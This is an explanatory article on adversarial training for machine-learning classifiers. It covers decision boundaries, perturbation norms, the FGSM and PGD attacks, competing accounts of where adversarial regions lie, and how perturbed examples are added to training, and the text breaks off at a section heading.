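# Adversarial training: filling adversarial regions of input space with injected examples

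## Classifiers, decision boundaries and adversarial examples

Adversarial training is a way of making machine-learning classifiers harder to fool. A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "spam" or "legitimate" for an email, or "cat" or "ostrich" for a photograph. Most inputs that an ordinary classifier gets right have almost identical neighbors that it gets wrong, and an attacker who looks for them can usually find them. In adversarial training, the developer looks for these inputs first, labels them correctly and trains the classifier on them. A competing idea is to keep the model simple, so that it has fewer irregularities for an attacker to exploit.

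### Inputs as points, classifiers as maps

A classifier works on numbers, so an email or photograph first has to be converted into a list of numbers, called features. A spam filter may have one feature for each word in its vocabulary, set to 1 if the word occurs in the message and 0 if it doesn't. A greyscale image has one feature per pixel, its brightness, usually on a scale from 0 to 1. A colour image has three features per pixel (red, green and blue), so a 32×32 colour image has 3,072 features.

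Two numbers specify a point on a sheet of paper, three specify a point in a room, and 3,072 specify a point in a space with 3,072 axes. Nobody can picture such a space, but the familiar formulas for distance and direction still apply. Every possible 32×32 colour image is one point in this input space, and the great majority of these images look like static.

Goodfellow, McDaniel and Papernot (2018), in *Making Machine Learning Robust Against Adversarial Inputs*, describe a classifier as a map of the input space, with one label for each region. The decision boundary is the surface where the label changes. A linear classifier multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds up the results, so its boundary is flat. A neural network applies several layers of such sums with a nonlinear step after each, so its boundary can bend and fold. The learned boundary only approximates the correct one,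 because there are few training examples, the chosen family of models is limited, or training does not find the best weights. The classifier mislabels inputs that fall between the two boundaries. An area between them is an adversarial region if an attacker can reach it from an ordinary input.

The loss is a number that measures how wrong the model's output is for one input and its correct label. It is close to zero when the model gives the correct class a high probability and grows as that probability falls. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the total loss over the training examples, using the gradient, a list of how fast the loss changes as each weight changes. An attacker can instead hold the weights fixed and compute the gradient with respect to the input. This gradient shows whether making each pixel brighter or darker would raise the loss, and how steeply.

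A model's capacity is the range of functions it can represent, which limits how complex a decision boundary it can draw. *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) describes the trade-off in choosing capacity. At one extreme, a lookup table reproduces every training label but can't label new inputs. A linear function generalizes to new inputs, but may be too simple to fit complex data.

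Capacity has three common measures, which can disagree. The simplest is parameter count, the number of adjustable values in the model. A linear classifier that sorts 28×28 images into ten classes has 7,850 parameters, and adding two hidden layers of 100 units each raises the total to 89,610. Weight norm measures how large the parameters are, for instance by the sum of their squares, so two networks of the same size can have very different norms. VC dimension, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis, is the largest number of points that can be placed so that a classifier can produce every possible two-class labelling of them by changing its parameters. Straight lines in a plane can produce all eight labellings of three suitably placed points, but they can't produce all sixteen labellings of any four points, so their VC dimension is three.

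Most of the experiments use one of three image collections:

- MNIST has 70,000 greyscale handwritten digits, each 28×28 pixels.
- CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour photographs, each 32×32 pixels, in ten classes such as ships and frogs.
- ImageNet, in its usual version, has about 1.3 million training photographs in 1,000 classes.

### Measuring a small change

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a model gets it wrong. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) gives the usual example of two panda pictures that look the same to a person, although the network recognises the panda in only one.

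The perturbation budget ε defines how slight the alteration must be. If x is the original input and x + δ the altered one, ε is the largest size that δ may have. Some such limit is needed because a large enough alteration can change the correct answer. As Goodfellow, McDaniel and Papernot point out, if an attacker paints a yield symbol over a stop sign, a classifier that then outputs "yield" has made no mistake.

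The size of δ depends on how one measures it. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) lists three norms in wide use, and *Feature Squeezing* (2017) gives their formulas:

- The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single feature.
- The L2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes.
- The L0 norm is the number of features changed, however large the changes.

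Take an image of three grey pixels, each with brightness 0.5, and two ways of altering it.

| Change to the three pixels | L∞ | L2 | L0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.1, −0.1, +0.1 | 0.1 | 0.17 | 3 |
| +0.3, 0, 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 |

An L∞ budget of 0.1 allows the first change but not the second, while an L0 budget of one pixel allows only the second. The differences between the norms grow with the number of features. Changing each of the 3,072 numbers in a small colour image by 0.03, which a person would barely notice, gives an L2 distance of about 1.66, while changing just one of those numbers from 0 to 1 gives an L2 distance of 1.

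None of the three distance measures accurately models human vision. A photograph shifted sideways by one pixel looks the same but may be far from the original under all three. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* used them largely because other researchers did, and left the search for a better measure to future work.

### Clean accuracy and robust accuracy

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that the model classifies correctly. *RobustBench* (2020), a standardised benchmark for defences, defines robust accuracy as the share of inputs that the model classifies correctly under every permitted perturbation.

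Nobody can check every perturbation of an image, and *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) describes the general problem as computationally intractable. Researchers therefore run an attack and count the inputs that the model still classifies correctly. If a model classifies 90 of 100 test images correctly and an attack breaks 40 of those, its reported robust accuracy is 50%. A better attack that breaks ten more lowers the figure to 40%, although the model has not changed. Reported robust accuracy is thus an upper bound on the true value, and a weak or badly tuned attack makes a poor defence look good. Certified methods prove that no permitted perturbation can make the model misclassify a given input. They give a lower bound, which according to *RobustBench* is often well below the true value.

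### What the attacker knows

The standard assumption is that the attack is white-box. In a white-box attack, according to *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026), the attacker has the model's architecture, parameters, loss function and gradients, and knows how the defence works. The attacker may alter the input within the budget but can't change the training data, the training procedure or the parameters. Few real attackers have this much access, but assuming it tests the worst case, so the result doesn't depend on the defender keeping a secret.

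A black-box attacker, who doesn't know the model's parameters, can still fool it with a transfer attack. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) describes how the attacker trains a substitute model for the same task, uses white-box methods to make adversarial examples against it, and tries them on the target. The substitute can have a different architecture. *SoK* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2016), a survey of security and privacy in machine learning, reports a case in which attackers labelled synthetic inputs by querying a remote classifier, then trained a substitute on them. The remote classifier mislabelled 84% of the adversarial examples made with the substitute.

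### From spam filters to deep networks

Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, trace research on adversarial examples to work on spam in 2004. Many accounts start in 2014 with image recognition, which they call a misconception.

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) tested a naive Bayes filter, which adds up the evidence from each word separately, on 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spam messages. The filter missed 94 of the spam messages when they were unaltered, and all 481 when a simulated spammer could add as many as 20 innocent-looking words to each. The paper proposed a filter that also estimated how likely each message was to be disguised spam. This filter missed 93 spam messages and flagged no legitimate mail. The paper assumed that the spammer and the defender knew everything about each other. Lowd and Meek's *Adversarial Learning* soon dropped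 that assumption for the attacker and gave efficient methods for learning enough about a linear filter from the outside to get past it.

For some years, researchers hoped that nonlinear classifiers would hold up better. Biggio and Roli recall a nonlinear detector of malicious PDF files whose designers could evade it with only 0.025% of their malicious samples. But their attack was effectively one suited to linear classifiers. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) used the gradient instead in *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time*, which first appeared in 2013. Their features were counts of keywords in a PDF file, which an attacker can easily increase but can't safely reduce. A linear detector almost always failed after 5 to 10 added keywords. Its gradient is the same everywhere, so the attack added the most useful keyword until it reached a cap, then moved on to the next.

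Neural networks looked much harder to evade in the same experiment because their output was nearly flat far from the decision boundary, so the attack had almost no gradient to follow and stalled. It made progress again once Biggio and colleagues added a term that pulled the search towards the features of legitimate files. This situation, in which gradients no longer lead an attacker to errors that still exist, was later called gradient masking.

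Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) came across the problem by accident in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. According to Biggio and Roli, they were trying to find out what deep networks learn, and expected that they would have to visibly change the object in a picture to change a network's answer. Instead, changes too small to notice made a well-known ImageNet network label assorted photographs "ostrich". They could change the answer this way for every sample they tried on every network they studied. They called the altered inputs "adversarial examples".

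Random noise lowers accuracy far less than deliberate changes of the same size. On MNIST, deliberate changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero, while random noise with a standard deviation of 1 reduced it only to 51%, even though the digits were hardly readable.

Szegedy and colleagues also split the MNIST training images into two halves and trained separate networks on them. Adversarial examples made for a network from the first half, scaled up to a standard deviation of 0.1, fooled a network from the second half 43% of the time, compared with 2.7% for random noise of the same size. Without the scaling, the rate was only 5.9%, so the examples did transfer, but much less effectively than a direct attack. Because the two networks had no training data in common, the errors they share are hard to attribute to the quirks of one training run.

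### Two remedies

Szegedy and colleagues suggested adding adversarial examples to the training data with their correct labels. They kept a pool of these examples, continually replaced part of it with new ones, and mixed the pool into the ordinary training set. A small network trained this way misclassified under 1.2% of the MNIST test digits, compared with 1.6% for a network of the same size trained with weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and about 1.3% with dropout, which switches off random units during training.

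These are errors on clean digits. Szegedy and colleagues were aiming for better generalisation and reported no test of the retrained network against new attacks, although Papernot and colleagues later credited the paper with showing a gain in robustness. The improvement appeared only when Szegedy and colleagues made adversarial examples for the outputs of each layer and used them to train the layers above. Each example required a slow, computationally intensive optimisation, which, as *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) notes, made the method impractical at the time.

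The idea had forerunners. Biggio and Roli trace it to Dalvi and colleagues, which is partly fair. Dalvi and colleagues' main method, from 2004, adjusted probabilities. They retrained the filter on altered mail only when the spammer and the filter played repeated rounds, and they used the filter's own classifications as labels. In the version where the spammer added words, the game never reached a stable state. Words that disguised spam in one round became suspicious in the next and useful again in the round after that. Biggio and colleagues also mentioned adding attack samples to the training set, in half a sentence of their conclusion.

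The other remedy comes from Barreno and colleagues, who in 2006 proposed regularisation. Ordinary training picks the function f with the lowest total loss on the training examples. Regularised training adds a charge for complexity and minimises

Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ) + λJ(f),

where ℓ is the loss on one example, J(f) grows with the complexity of f (it may be as simple as the sum of the squared weights) and λ sets the price. The penalty smooths the solution, in their words "removing complexity that an adversary might exploit in attacks". It also makes the result depend less on the exact training data, which leaves an adversary less room to influence what the model learns.

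That last argument concerns an adversary who corrupts training data. Their running example was an attacker who slips misleading traffic into the training data of a network intrusion detector. They recommended regularisation only against attacks of this kind. They proposed hiding information from someone who probes a finished model, and randomisation if the attack is targeted. They described all their defences as speculative. Ten years later, Papernot and colleagues made the same division. Their survey describes regularisation as removing complexity that an adversary can exploit, and lists it among the defences against corrupted training data. It discusses correctly labelled adversarial examples under attacks at inference time, when training is over.

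So the two remedies were first proposed against different attackers, and the 2006 proposal is not evidence that a simpler model has fewer adversarial regions. The 2013 paper has a closer precedent for that claim. Szegedy and colleagues computed, for each layer of a network, a cap on how far its output can move when its input moves by a given distance, and suggested penalising large caps during training. Small enough caps guarantee that no adversarial example exists within a given distance, but large caps don't show whether one exists.

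## Where adversarial regions lie and how large they are

*Machine Learning in Adversarial Settings* (McDaniel, Papernot and Celik, 2016) explains adversarial examples with a drawing of a two-dimensional input space. A smooth curve marks the correct boundary between two classes, such as spam and legitimate mail. A straight dashed line marks the boundary a model learned from a few training examples, all of which it classifies correctly. The "adversarial regions" lie between the curve and the line.

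According to McDaniel and colleagues, the model in the drawing isn't faulty, because it fits all of its data and nobody could build a better one without more samples or information.

The learned boundary in this drawing is too simple. It is straight where the correct boundary bends, so a simpler model would not help. Correctly labelled examples from the gap between the two boundaries would help if the model can bend its boundary to fit them. The article also mentions smoothing the decision boundary as a possible remedy, but smoothing would not change a line that is already straight.

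The drawing doesn't explain why the gap comes so close to almost every ordinary photograph, and its two dimensions are a poor guide to an input space with 3,072. Researchers disagree about the shape of the regions. The shape matters for adversarial training because it determines how many errors one injected example can correct.

### Scattered pockets

Szegedy and colleagues described adversarial examples as low-probability "pockets" that random sampling around an image rarely hits. They suggested that the errors might be like the rational numbers, which are extremely rare among the real numbers but lie arbitrarily close to every one of them. *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (Tanay and Griffin, 2016) turns this analogy into a toy classifier that labels irrational numbers correctly as positive or negative and gives every rational number the wrong sign.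 A real number picked at random is practically certain to be irrational, so the classifier gets a perfect test score even though there are errors arbitrarily close to every test number.

If networks were like this, injected examples would be useless, since correcting the network at one rational number would leave it wrong at all the others. Szegedy and colleagues proposed training on adversarial examples in the same paper, so they evidently didn't take the analogy that far. They also wrote that they didn't know how often such errors occur.

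The analogy can't be literally true of an ordinary neural network, because the network's output is continuous. If a wrong class has the highest score at one point, it also has the highest score throughout some small ball around that point. Adversarial regions could still be many small, separate pockets, but Tanay and Griffin object that nobody has explained why training would produce them.

### Half-spaces

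*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* describes the opposite picture, with errors occupying broad regions behind nearly flat boundaries. Suppose an attacker changes each of a linear classifier's n features by ε, up or down according to the sign of that feature's weight. If the weights have average absolute value m, the score changes by εmn. With n = 3,072, m = 0.1 and ε = 0.03, the score changes by about 9, even though each feature changes by only 0.03.

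On this account, the direction of the change matters more than the exact point it reaches. When Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy moved an MNIST digit progressively further in one such direction, the wrong answers formed long unbroken stretches, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that adversarial examples lie in fine pockets. The account could also explain why adversarial examples transfer between models, because different networks may all resemble the same linear classifier. When a deep network and a linear one both mislabelled an adversarial digit, they chose the same wrong class 84.6% of the time. The figure was only 54.3% for the deep network and a radial basis function network, whose units respond only to inputs near a stored centre.

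Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, tested the half-space picture by comparing two kinds of error. They added random noise with standard deviation σ to every feature of an image and recorded the share μ of noisy copies that the model got wrong. If the errors lie behind a flat boundary, the L2 distance from the clean image to the nearest error is

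d = −σ Φ⁻¹(μ),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. For an error rate of 1%, Φ⁻¹(0.01) is about −2.33, so noise with σ = 0.1 implies an error at distance 0.23. In 3,072 dimensions a typical noisy copy is 5.54 away from the original, more than twenty times as far. Noise spreads its movement over thousands of directions, nearly all of which run parallel to the boundary. An attacker puts the whole movement into the one direction that crosses it.

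For CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks, Ford and colleagues found the noise level at which the network misclassified 1% of the noisy copies of each test image, then used an iterative attack to look for the nearest error. Most images fell close to the line that the formula predicts, but the fit is looser for individual images. With noise of σ = 0.08, one ImageNet picture of a panda was labeled "miniature poodle" 0.1% of the time, which implies an error at distance 0.246. The attack found a "poodle" error at 0.189, but when it could aim for any wrong class, it found an error at 0.024. The flat boundary of the "poodle" region was therefore much farther from the image than the nearest boundary.

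Ford and colleagues also apply the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, a theorem that holds for any model. For a given error rate in noise, the typical noisy image is farthest from an error when the errors fill a half-space. So if a model mislabels 1% of noisy copies at σ = 0.1, at least half of those copies lie within 0.23 of an error, whatever the shape of the model's boundary. If the errors lay in pockets instead, they would only be closer. The theorem covers only noisy images, so the evidence for clean images is the measured fit.

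If many errors lie behind one boundary, an injected example that pushes the boundary back corrects many of them at once. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training increased both the distance to the nearest error and the amount of noise the network could tolerate. The adversarially trained network also deviated most from the linear prediction, with errors farther away than its noise tolerance implied.

MNIST was an exception. An adversarially trained network classified 78.2% of digits correctly in noise with σ = 0.3, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary network. With "pepper" noise, the adversarially trained network scored 27.5% and the ordinary one 81.4%. The adversarially trained network seems to have learned to round each pixel to black or white, which removes small changes without helping it handle other kinds of damage.

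### Tilted boundaries

Tanay and Griffin reject the linear account as it stands. A larger image gives the attacker more features to change, and so a way to shift the classifier's score further, but the score of the unaltered image grows in proportion. They enlarged MNIST images of 3s and 7s from 28×28 to 200×200 pixels and trained a linear classifier on each version. The larger images had more than fifty times as many pixels, but the changes needed to fool the classifier were just as visible as in the originals.

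They also showed that linearity alone doesn't produce adversarial examples, by building a problem in which a linear classifier has none. In each 100×100-pixel image, the left half is random noise and the right half is all black in one class and all white in the other. The trained classifier ignores the left half and gives every pixel on the right about the same weight. An attacker who follows its gradient turns the black half grey and then white, and the resulting image actually belongs to the other class.

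In their own explanation, the training images lie close to a surface with far fewer dimensions than the input space. The decision boundary has to cross this surface in the right place, but the data hardly constrain its angle. For example, if two classes in a plane are at (−1, 0) and (1, 0), a vertical boundary through the origin is at distance 1 from both. A boundary tilted 81 degrees about the origin still separates them perfectly but is only 0.16 away from each.

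Real data vary a little in every direction, so tilting the boundary changes some labels, but it can change very few. In Tanay and Griffin's example, the data have a variance of 1 in one direction and one millionth in the other, and turning the boundary from 9 to 81 degrees changes the label of only 0.2% of the data. They measure the strength of adversarial examples by the angle between a linear boundary and that of the nearest-centroid classifier, which assigns each input to the class with the closer average. The strongest adversarial examples come from tilts that don't improve accuracy. Tanay and Griffin regard these tilts as overfitting and recommend regularisation. The boundary in their account is therefore too flexible, whereas the one McDaniel and colleagues drew is not flexible enough.

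Injected examples should work well against tilting. In the two-point example, suppose the model must also be right at every point within 0.5 of each original. The boundary can then tilt by at most 60 degrees, and a single injected point on the wrong side of the 81-degree line is enough to rule that line out. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) conjectures that adversarial training likewise removes tilting in deep networks along directions in which the data vary little. Its evidence is indirect. After training against stronger attacks, a network's adversarial examples lay closer to the surface of natural images.

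Tilting can't be the whole explanation. As *The dimpled Manifold Model* points out, Tanay and Griffin's mathematics covers only the linear case. Some adversarial examples also lie on the data surface, where tilting away from the surface is irrelevant. *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (2018) studied a network trying to tell two concentric spheres apart, a task where the data surface is known exactly. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018) report in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* that the main test used spheres in 500 dimensions and led to the conclusion that adversarial examples occur on the spheres. The spheres paper attributes them to a small error rate combined with high-dimensional geometry, which is close to the explanation Ford and colleagues give.

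### How far a class extends through input space

These accounts all concern inputs near ordinary images. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, instead ask how much of the whole input space a network confidently assigns to one class. For example, they define a network's perceptual manifold for cats as the set of all images to which it assigns the label "cat" with probability above 0.9. If this set extends through nearly all of input space, then every picture of a dog is close to some image in it.

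To sample the set, they start from an image of pure random noise and compute the gradient of the log-probability of "cat" with respect to the pixels. They take a step that raises it, clip any pixel value that has left the range from 0 to 1, and repeat until the probability passes 0.9. They collected up to a million samples in this way and measured how many dimensions they spread over. Their main measure is the participation ratio,

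d = (Σ λᵢ)² / Σ λᵢ²,

where the λᵢ are the variances of the samples along a set of perpendicular axes, chosen so that the samples are uncorrelated between them. If the samples vary equally along three axes and not at all along the rest, the ratio is 3. If they vary equally along all 3,072 axes of a CIFAR-10 image, it is 3,072.

The ratio was about 3,060 for a standard network with 94.78% clean accuracy and no robust accuracy, and about 10 for real photographs of a single class. A second measure, based on the distances from each sample to its two nearest neighbours, gave at least 500 for the network and about 20 for the photographs. On ImageNet, the figures were more than 130,000 of 150,528 dimensions for the network and about 20 for the photographs. Salvatore and colleagues also tested CLIP, a model that matches images to text. The set of images that matched a string of random letters had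 about as many dimensions as the set for "a photo of a bedroom", and samples from both looked like noise.

They then compared 18 CIFAR-10 networks from the RobustBench collection. The dimension fell as robust accuracy rose, to about 250 for the most robust network. The fall was uneven, and a network with 43% robust accuracy still had ratios from about 1,400 to 3,000, depending on the class. Its samples were unrecognisable. In a network with 71% robust accuracy, some samples from classes with ratios of 140, 133 and 80 looked like a horse, a dog and a deer.

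Salvatore and colleagues connect dimension to distance with a simple model. They replace the confident set with an ellipsoid of dimension d, placed at random in a space of dimension D, and pick a random image. The expected squared distance between them is approximately

(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²,

where R is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's radii. Two random numbers between 0 and 1 differ by 1/6 in mean square. In each of the D − d directions in which the ellipsoid has no thickness, nothing can reduce this difference, so each direction adds 1/6. The second term is whatever distance remains in the other directions once the point has reached the edge of the ellipsoid.

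With D = 3,072 and radii large enough for the second term to vanish, the squared distance is about 510 for d = 10 and 470 for d = 250. For a full-dimensional ellipsoid Salvatore and colleagues report a drop to about 50. (With the radii they used, spread evenly from 6 to 30, the formula itself gives only about 11, because it treats the ellipsoid as a sphere.)

Either figure is still too large for an attack to succeed. On CIFAR-10 the usual L∞ budget is 8/255, which limits the squared L2 distance to about 3. The ellipsoid model therefore shows that more dimensions bring the set closer, but not that they bring it within an attacker's reach. In actual networks the measured distance fell towards zero as the dimension rose, so their confident sets are much closer to a random image than an ellipsoid would be.

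Salvatore and colleagues conclude that robustness is impossible without lowering the dimension. Their evidence is a correlation across existing networks; they didn't train a network to lower its dimension and then attack it. The most robust networks in the collection were adversarially trained, and adversarial training may lower the dimension and raise robust accuracy through separate mechanisms.

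The threshold of 0.9 is also a problem. Robust networks typically give the right class a probability of only 60% to 70% on photographs that they classify correctly, while standard networks often give 95% or more. Robust networks therefore rarely reach 0.9, and some of the fall in dimension may reflect their lower confidence.

The sampling method also makes the measured dimension depend partly on distance. Each sample starts as noise that varies equally in all 3,072 dimensions. If a very short walk reaches 0.9, the sample is still almost the same noise, and the participation ratio will be close to 3,072 whatever the set looks like further away. Strictly speaking, the set has full dimension for any network with continuous output, robust or not, and the ratio only describes how evenly the samples spread. Salvatore and colleagues also left out networks with gradient masking, and the sampling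 failed for one class in each of two networks.

Some of the result holds despite these objections. Distances measured from real photographs were only slightly shorter than those from noise and closely tracked them, and the trend across networks also appeared on ImageNet. Standard networks give confident labels to images that mean nothing to a person, in almost any direction from almost any starting point, and robust networks do so less. Whether shrinking these sets would make a network robust is still unknown. The obvious test would be to shrink them without using adversarial examples and then attack the network.

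### Why nobody can fill the regions point by point

Adversarial training cannot fill adversarial regions with correctly labelled points until no gaps remain, because there are too many possible points. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, each stored as one of 256 levels. If an attacker may move each number by up to 8 levels in either direction, each can take 17 values (fewer if it starts near either end of the scale). A single image then has about 17³⁰⁷², or 10³⁷⁸⁰, permitted neighbours.

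A training run of 200 passes over 50,000 images, with one adversarial example per image in each pass, injects 10⁷ points, or 200 per image. Even if the attacker is restricted to the corners of the box, where every number moves by exactly 8 levels up or down, there are 2³⁰⁷², or about 10⁹²⁵, candidates around each image. Most neighbours need no correction, since random changes of this size rarely fool a network. But if only one in a billion neighbours in the full box were wrong, there would be about 10³⁷⁷¹ errors around each image.

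Khoury and Hadfield-Menell reach a similar conclusion for continuous space. They treat the data as a surface and require a classifier to be correct everywhere within a given distance of it, a region that forms a tube around the surface. Even when balls of that radius around the training examples cover the entire surface, they miss almost all of the tube. For a flat 10-dimensional surface in a 3,072-dimensional space, with examples on a regular grid, their formula implies that the balls cover at most about four parts in a trillion of the tube's volume. This is because nearly all of that volume is close to the tube's outer edge, and a ball reaches the edge only directly above its own centre.

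Adversarial training can only work if the model extends the corrections to regions without injected examples. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell show that the number of training examples needed depends on how the model does this. They compare a learner that is guaranteed to be right only inside the balls around training examples with a nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the closest training example. For two parallel flat surfaces of dimension k, the first learner needs at least 2^(k/2) times as many examples as the second, or at least 32 times as many when k is 10. They warn that if a model behaves arbitrarily outside the balls, adversarial examples will remain and will probably be easy to find.

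Neural networks don't behave arbitrarily in adversarial regions. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, adversarial training cut the error rate on test digits under a single-step attack from 89.4% to 17.9%, even though it injected points only around the training digits.

The choice of points matters too. When Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy injected random points from the same box instead, the error rate was still 86.2% with one kind of noise and 90.4% with another. On average, random noise doesn't move an image towards the boundary, so the model already classifies most of these points correctly.

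Paknezhad, Ngo and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Adversarial Vulnerability with a Data Sparsity Hypothesis*, attribute adversarial examples to large regions without training data, combined with so many spare parameters that very different decision boundaries fit the data equally well. They used noise to generate unlabelled points spread widely around the training data, and penalised steep changes in the network's output at each of them. On MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Imagenette, a small subset of ImageNet, this moved the boundary farther from the data than the same penalty did without the extra points.

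Corrections learned from training images don't always extend to new images. Ford and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on images with random noise of up to σ = 0.15. At that noise level, it labelled 99.9% of the training images correctly but only 77.5% of the test images. Corrections also weaken with distance from the original image. *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* cites earlier work in which an adversarially trained network still made errors just beyond the distance covered in training.

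## How perturbed examples are made and added to training

Adversarial training can inject only a few hundred points around each image, so it uses most of its computing time to choose them. It searches for points that the current model gets wrong, trains the model to classify them correctly, and then searches again because each round of training moves the decision boundary.

### One training step

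Networks learn from small random groups of training examples, called batches. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, write the standard procedure as a short algorithm, which comes to this:

1. Take a batch of training inputs x with their labels y.
2. Hold the weights fixed. For each x, search for a perturbation δ that makes the loss at x + δ large, changing no feature by more than ε.
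3. Give x + δ the label y, whatever the model outputs for it.
4. Compute the loss on the perturbed batch, and its gradient with respect to the weights.
5. Move the weights a small step against that gradient.
6. Go on to the next batch and attack the new weights.

Adversarial training differs from ordinary training only in searching for a perturbation and giving the perturbed image the original image's label. In each epoch (one pass through all the training data), every image gets a new perturbation, made against different weights.

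### FGSM: one gradient

The search has to find the highest loss in a box with thousands of dimensions. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* makes this easy by treating the loss as linear near x. If g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, then

ℓ(x + δ) ≈ ℓ(x) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ.

Each term depends on the change to one feature only, so the attacker can maximise the terms separately. The term gᵢδᵢ is largest when δᵢ has the same sign as gᵢ and is as big as the budget allows. This gives the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

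δ = ε · sign(g).

The predicted rise in the loss is ε times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. The attack needs only one gradient computation. A final step, described explicitly in *SORA* (2026), clips any pixel outside the valid range.

FGSM changes every pixel by the same amount because the perturbation is limited in L∞ norm. *A Survey of Robust Adversarial Training in Pattern Recognition* (Qian, Huang and colleagues, 2022) gives the solution for other norms. With an L2 limit of ε, the best perturbation points along the gradient, δ = εg/‖g‖₂. With an L1 limit, which caps the sum of the absolute changes, the attacker should change only the feature with the steepest gradient, by the full amount allowed.

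For a linear two-class model such as logistic regression, FGSM finds the exact worst-case perturbation in the box. One such model, trained to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, misclassified 1.6% of clean digits and 99% of digits perturbed by FGSM with ε = 0.25. In a deep network, the gradient changes between x and x + δ, so a single full-sized step can miss the worst-case perturbation.

### PGD: several gradients

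Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard attack for training. It starts from a random δ in the box and repeats

δ ← clip(δ + α · sign(g), −ε, ε),

where α is the step size and g is now the gradient at x + δ. Clipping is the "projection": it returns any feature that has gone over the budget to the nearest permitted value.

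A small invented example shows the difference between the two attacks. An input has two features and the budget is ε = 0.1. Let u and v be the changes to the features, and let the wrong class's score exceed the right class's by

m = −0.4 + 4u + v − 30uv.

The classifier is right as long as m is negative. The loss, log(1 + eᵐ), rises with m, so the attacker can try to increase the loss by raising m, whose gradient is (4 − 30v, 1 − 30u).

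At the unaltered input, m is −0.4 and the gradient is (4, 1). Both entries are positive, so FGSM raises both features by 0.1. The linear approximation predicts m = +0.1, which would be a misclassification, but it leaves out the product term. With that term included, the true value is −0.4 + 0.4 + 0.1 − 0.3 = −0.2, so the classifier is still right.

Now run PGD with α = 0.04 from the random start (−0.02, 0.03).

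| Step | u | v | Gradient at this point | m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | −0.02 | 0.03 | (3.1, 1.6) | −0.43 |
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.07 | (1.9, 0.4) | −0.29 |
| 2 | 0.06 | 0.10 (clipped from 0.11) | (1.0, −0.8) | −0.24 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.06 | (2.2, −2.0) | −0.12 |
| 4 | 0.10 (clipped from 0.14) | 0.02 | (3.4, −2.0) | −0.04 |
| 5 | 0.10 (clipped) | −0.02 | (4.6, −2.0) | +0.04 |
| 6 | 0.10 (clipped) | −0.06 | (5.8, −2.0) | +0.12 |
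| 7 | 0.10 (clipped) | −0.10 | (7.0, −2.0) | +0.20 |

After two steps the second entry of the gradient turns negative, and the attack starts to lower the second feature again. It crosses the decision boundary at step 5 and ends at the corner (0.1, −0.1), the worst point in the box.

Real loss surfaces have many peaks, so PGD might stop on a low one. Mądry and colleagues checked this by running the attack on a handful of images, with 100,000 random starts for each. The runs ended at widely separated points, but the final losses for any one image were nearly the same. They concluded that PGD is about as strong as any attack that relies on gradients alone, though they granted that isolated higher peaks might exist that gradient methods don't find. During training they used one random start per image, since each epoch draws a new one.

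### Adding a fixed set once

The simplest way to use adversarial examples is to attack a trained model once, add the results to the training set with their correct labels, and retrain. However, the stored examples were computed against the old weights, so they may not fool the retrained model.

In the two-feature example, the stored point would be (0.1, −0.1). Suppose the rest of the training data fixes every coefficient except the 30. Retraining could lower it to 5, which makes m = −0.05 at the stored point, so the model now classifies that point correctly. But at (0.1, 0.1), where FGSM had failed before, m has risen to +0.05, so the model now misclassifies a point outside the stored set. More training on the stored point would make this new error worse, but a fresh attack on the new weights would find it.

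Ensemble adversarial training adds examples made against other networks that have already been trained. According to Mądry and colleagues, a white-box PGD attack still reliably fools networks trained this way. Szegedy and colleagues had earlier kept renewing their pool of examples. *Efficient Adversarial Training with Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2019) carries perturbations over from one epoch to the next to save time.

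### Mixing clean and perturbed inputs

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy made new FGSM examples at every step and trained on the clean and the perturbed version of each input together. Their objective is

α ℓ(x) + (1 − α) ℓ(x + ε · sign(g)),

where α is now the weight on the clean input. They set it to 0.5, their first guess, and didn't try other values.

On MNIST, adversarial training lowered the error rate on clean digits from 0.94% to 0.84%. With a larger network and a different rule for when to stop training, the error rate averaged 0.78% over five runs. The FGSM test described earlier, in which the error rate fell from 89.4% to 17.9%, used an ε of 0.25. The network still assigned an average probability of 81.4% to its wrong answers.

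These figures are now mainly of historical interest. The test used the same single-step attack as training, and networks trained this way later proved vulnerable to iterative attacks.

### Why random noise is no substitute

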